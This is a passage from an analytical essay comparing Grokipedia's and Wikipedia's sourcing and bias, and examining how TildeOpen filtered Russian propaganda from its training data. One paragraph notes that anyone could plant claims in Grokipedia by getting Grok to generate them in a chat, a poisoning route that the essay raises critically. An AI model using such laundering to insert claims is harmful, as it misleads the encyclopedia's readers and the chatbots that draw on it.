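The ratings in the first three rows come from Wikipedia's own list of perennial sources, so they are likely to favor Wikipedia. Triedman works part-time for the Wikimedia Foundation's commercial arm, though the study was independent of it. Wikipedia also does better on a separate set of reliability scores, which combines several expert ratings of news sites. The least reliable sites by those scores make up only 0.03% of Grokipedia's citations, but that is three times their share on Wikipedia. Neither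 set rates most of the sources that the two encyclopedias cite.

Grokipedia's articles are also much longer and have about twice as many citations. Taking that into account, Grokipedia has about a fifth more citations to generally reliable sources than Wikipedia, and nearly four times as many to generally unreliable ones. So Grok finds good sources, but it seems to do little to keep out bad ones. It cited the Nazi website Stormfront 42 times, and it linked 2,903 times to China's *Global Times* and 778 times to Iran's Press TV, state media that Wikipedia hardly uses.

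About a thousand of Grokipedia's citations linked to conversations with Grok. An early passage in the article on the Belgian politician Guy Verhofstadt relied on a chat in which a user had asked Grok to "dig up some dirt" on him. Anyone could put a claim into the encyclopedia by first getting Grok to generate it in a chat, which takes much less work than publishing a network of websites.

Researchers in Dublin later compared Grokipedia with Wikipedia across nearly 18,000 of the most-edited articles. Trinity College Dublin's *Grokipedia selectively drawing on more right-leaning news sources, new study* (2026) reports that many Grokipedia articles closely resembled Wikipedia's, while a substantial group differed markedly in style, sources and political leaning.

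These differences might have made Grokipedia more neutral if Wikipedia was already slanted. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* tested this by having Grok, Claude, Mistral and DeepSeek models rate the bias of articles about 1,394 members of governments around the world. The models found bias in 39% of their ratings for Grokipedia and 30% for Wikipedia. Grokipedia favoured politicians from economically right-wing parties, while Wikipedia slightly favoured those from socially liberal ones. The politicians' ideology explained about 22% of the variation in Grokipedia's ratings and 6% in Wikipedia's.

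All four models rated Grokipedia as more biased, including Grok, though by a small margin. Grok's agreement makes it less likely that the result comes only from rival companies' models being biased against Musk's encyclopedia. Grokipedia doesn't define neutrality, so the study adapted Wikipedia's definition, but the ratings barely depended on the definition. Nobody has yet checked the ratings against human judgement.

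### The case for Grokipedia

Musk's criticism of Wikipedia resembles Sanger's complaint about source lists, and the slight liberal lean in the ratings of politicians gives it some support.

Bill Adair, who founded the fact-checking site PolitiFact, defends Grokipedia on more practical grounds. He counted 32 errors in its article about him, and a second article credits him with the career of a baseball player with the same name. Yet he thinks Wikipedia could learn from it. His Wikipedia biography has no errors but dwells on trivial events and contains no criticism of his work. He finds that Grok is good at finding details on obscure websites and can add balance where an article needs it. Rhododendrites, who is otherwise critical, also sees some value in opening an encyclopedia to primary and self-published sources. Few people write about journalists, for example, so a journalist's own writing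 could fill gaps and keep an article up to date.

These are good arguments for using a model to find material, but weaker ones for letting it publish without an editor, since Adair could spot the baseball career only because he knew his own life. Access to more sources also does not by itself make an article more accurate. In *LLMpedia*'s test, 79.1% of Grokipedia's claims were true and 1.8% were false, compared with 86.0% and 0.8% for an encyclopedia that the researchers had generated from a model's memory.

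People may read Grokipedia's claims without visiting it. DiResta and Robertson cite a March 2026 count by the marketing company Ahrefs, which found about 356,000 citations of Grokipedia in AI systems' answers, most of them in ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode. Wikipedia had about 25 million. The count doesn't show how often those answers were wrong, or whether they attributed the claims. But ChatGPT's users didn't choose to rely on Musk's encyclopedia, and during the five months when Grokipedia wasn't updated, chatbots that drew on it could have passed on errors that readers had already reported.

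### How Tilde filtered its Russian data

Tilde trained TildeOpen, a freely downloadable model with 30 billion weights, on 34 European languages. According to *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026), much of the training text came from public corpora, including CulturaX, where the *Nature* study had found a lot of Chinese state text.

TildeOpen's developers first excluded blacklisted websites in every language, including Russian state outlets banned by the European Union, sites restricted by Latvia's media regulator, and the Pravda network. They still found a lot of anti-Ukrainian propaganda in the remaining Russian text. They then used a standard statistical method to sort the Russian documents into 200 clusters based on which words tend to occur together, and removed every cluster whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects. These clusters contained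 about 5% of the Russian documents. About 77.5 billion tokens of Russian text remained, more than for any other human language except English, French, German and Polish.

Bergmanis and his co-authors cite Russian law to justify this. Since March 2022, publicly opposing the war in Ukraine has been punishable by up to 15 years in prison, and other laws restrict what people may say about homosexuality. Most Russian web text comes from Russia, so on these subjects it mainly reflects what people are allowed to write. Anyone who judged consensus by counting documents would mistake the result of censorship for agreement.

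A small example shows why this argument is strong and what its limits are. Suppose 100 people want to write about a war, 60 in favour and 40 against, and the threat of prison silences 38 of the opponents.

| Articles available to the model | In favour | Against | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the law | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| With the law | 60 | 2 | 97% |
| After blocking outlets that published 40 of the articles in favour | 20 | 2 | 91% |
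| After removing the whole subject | 0 | 0 | No articles |

The 97% is clearly misleading. Blocking outlets barely changes it, because supporters also write elsewhere and the opponents' articles are still missing. Removing the subject gets rid of that figure but cannot recover the 60% that an uncensored press would have shown. It also deletes the two articles whose authors took a risk by writing them.

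### What the topic filter may wrongly remove

Tilde's clusters group documents by subject, not viewpoint. A report on the war by an exiled Russian newspaper would use many of the same words as one by the state agency TASS, so the filter could easily remove both. It might also delete Russian-speaking Ukrainians' accounts of the invasion, memoirs of Soviet labour camps, and advice for gay teenagers. Bergmanis and colleagues concede that they may have lost social and cultural nuance, for example from discussion forums, but they do not estimate how much of the deleted text was propaganda. Reading a few hundred deleted documents would have given a rough estimate.

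TildeOpen can still learn about the war from its other 33 languages. The *Nature* team's experiment with Llama 2 suggests that what a model learns in one language partly carries over to others. A Russian speaker who asks about Crimea may therefore get an answer that draws mostly on Ukrainian, Polish or English text. That answer could well be more accurate than one based on Russian state media, but it would include less of what Russian opponents of the war have written.

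Nobody has measured whether the filter changes TildeOpen's answers. Tilde tested the model's grammar, reading comprehension, knowledge and translation, but not its political bias, and warns that the model may still reproduce Russian propaganda. Its researchers explain that suitable tests do not exist for most of their languages and that training comparison models was too expensive. Those are fair reasons not to train a second 30-billion-weight model, but Tilde could have trained two otherwise identical small models, one with the deleted documents and one without, and asked both the same questions about Crimea in Russian. The result is hard to predict, because a Ukrainian-oriented model in another study resisted Russian disinformation least when questioned in Russian.

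Tilde also cites NewsGuard's audit of chatbots as evidence of the threat, but the audit used leading questions, so the argument from Russian law is stronger without it.

### Four tests for an openly chosen source base

| Test | Ruwiki | Grokipedia | TildeOpen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the selection rule public? | Partly: articles must comply with Russian law | No | Mostly, but not the keywords or the company's own blacklist |
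| Can outsiders check the result? | Yes, by comparing page histories | They can read the articles, but the record of decisions is unreliable | Partly: many of the original corpora are public |
| Can someone appeal? | Not effectively where the law dictates the wording | Yes, to Grok | Banned outlets can go to court, but there is no known appeal against the topic filter |
| Does it treat every state alike? | No | Unknown without a rule | The blacklists cover all languages, but the topic filter covers only Russian |

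Ruwiki's changes are surprisingly easy to check. Trokhymovych and colleagues could trace them to individual words, which nobody can do for the documents that Tilde deleted. *Wikipedia and Grokipedia* (2026) notes that researchers can freely download Grokipedia's pages and edit data. But an outsider who finds a bad source in a Grokipedia article can't discover which instruction allowed it.

The sources that TildeOpen's filters exclude differ in their chances to appeal. RT France, one of the excluded broadcasters, challenged the EU ban in court and lost in July 2022, but the case came before Tilde built its model and did not concern training data. The author of a forum post that the filters removed would not know about the removal. Because the model is open, anyone who disagrees with the filters can train the model further on the missing material, but this takes expertise and money.

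TildeOpen is weakest on equal treatment. Tilde argues that its other languages come from places where people can express a range of views. But these include Turkish, with 35.6 billion tokens, and Trokhymovych and colleagues list Turkey with China among the states that have repeatedly blocked Wikipedia. Turkish text may be less distorted than Russian text on most subjects, but Tilde doesn't report checking this. If legal suppression is the reason for filtering, Tilde should filter text from every place where the law suppresses opposing views.

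### Whether filtering propaganda is imposing a line

A sceptic could say that Tilde and Ruwiki are doing the same thing. Both removed unwelcome text about the war and LGBT subjects, and both said the law required at least part of it. Tilde calls its exclusion of the banned Russian outlets a legal obligation, not an editorial choice, and Ruwiki's explanation is much the same. Whatever the motive, a model trained on either set of sources would show users a narrower range of Russian writing.

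People usually distinguish Tilde's filtering from Ruwiki's changes by their reasons and procedures. Procedure alone can't justify the distinction, because Ruwiki's changes are easier to trace than Tilde's. Even if Ruwiki published every change with the relevant law beside it, its article would still place a Ukrainian bay in Russia. A legal requirement isn't a good enough reason either, since a duty to remove a document is no evidence that the document is wrong. The EU rules that Tilde cites ban broadcasting and distribution, and it isn't clear that training a model counts as either. A better reason to exclude RT is the record that led Wikipedia's editors to rate it unreliable.

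Tilde argues that censorship, enforced by threats of prison, has made the sample unrepresentative. Others can test this claim by reading the laws and comparing what people publish inside and outside Russia. Ruwiki's reason, by contrast, gives no grounds for thinking that its version is more accurate. Ruwiki's editors also replaced the old answer with a required one, while Tilde removed material on all sides without adding any.

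A Russian developer could argue that European text about the war is also unrepresentative, because the EU bans Russian outlets. That argument has some force, and a fair-minded developer would want to know how much the bans have removed. But blocking a list of broadcasters leaves far more room for disagreement than threatening every citizen who speaks against a war, so the same test can justify treating Russian and European text differently. It could not justify deleting the writing of Russian opponents of the war, which is the best available evidence of what the law suppresses.

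Tilde could meet most of this objection with a narrower filter. It could publish a threshold for legal suppression, apply it to all 34 languages, and keep documents from exiled and independent outlets even when they cover the war. This would require a list of outlets, and people would argue about it as they do at Wikipedia's noticeboard. But the argument would be about named publications instead of a cluster of keywords that nobody outside the company has seen.
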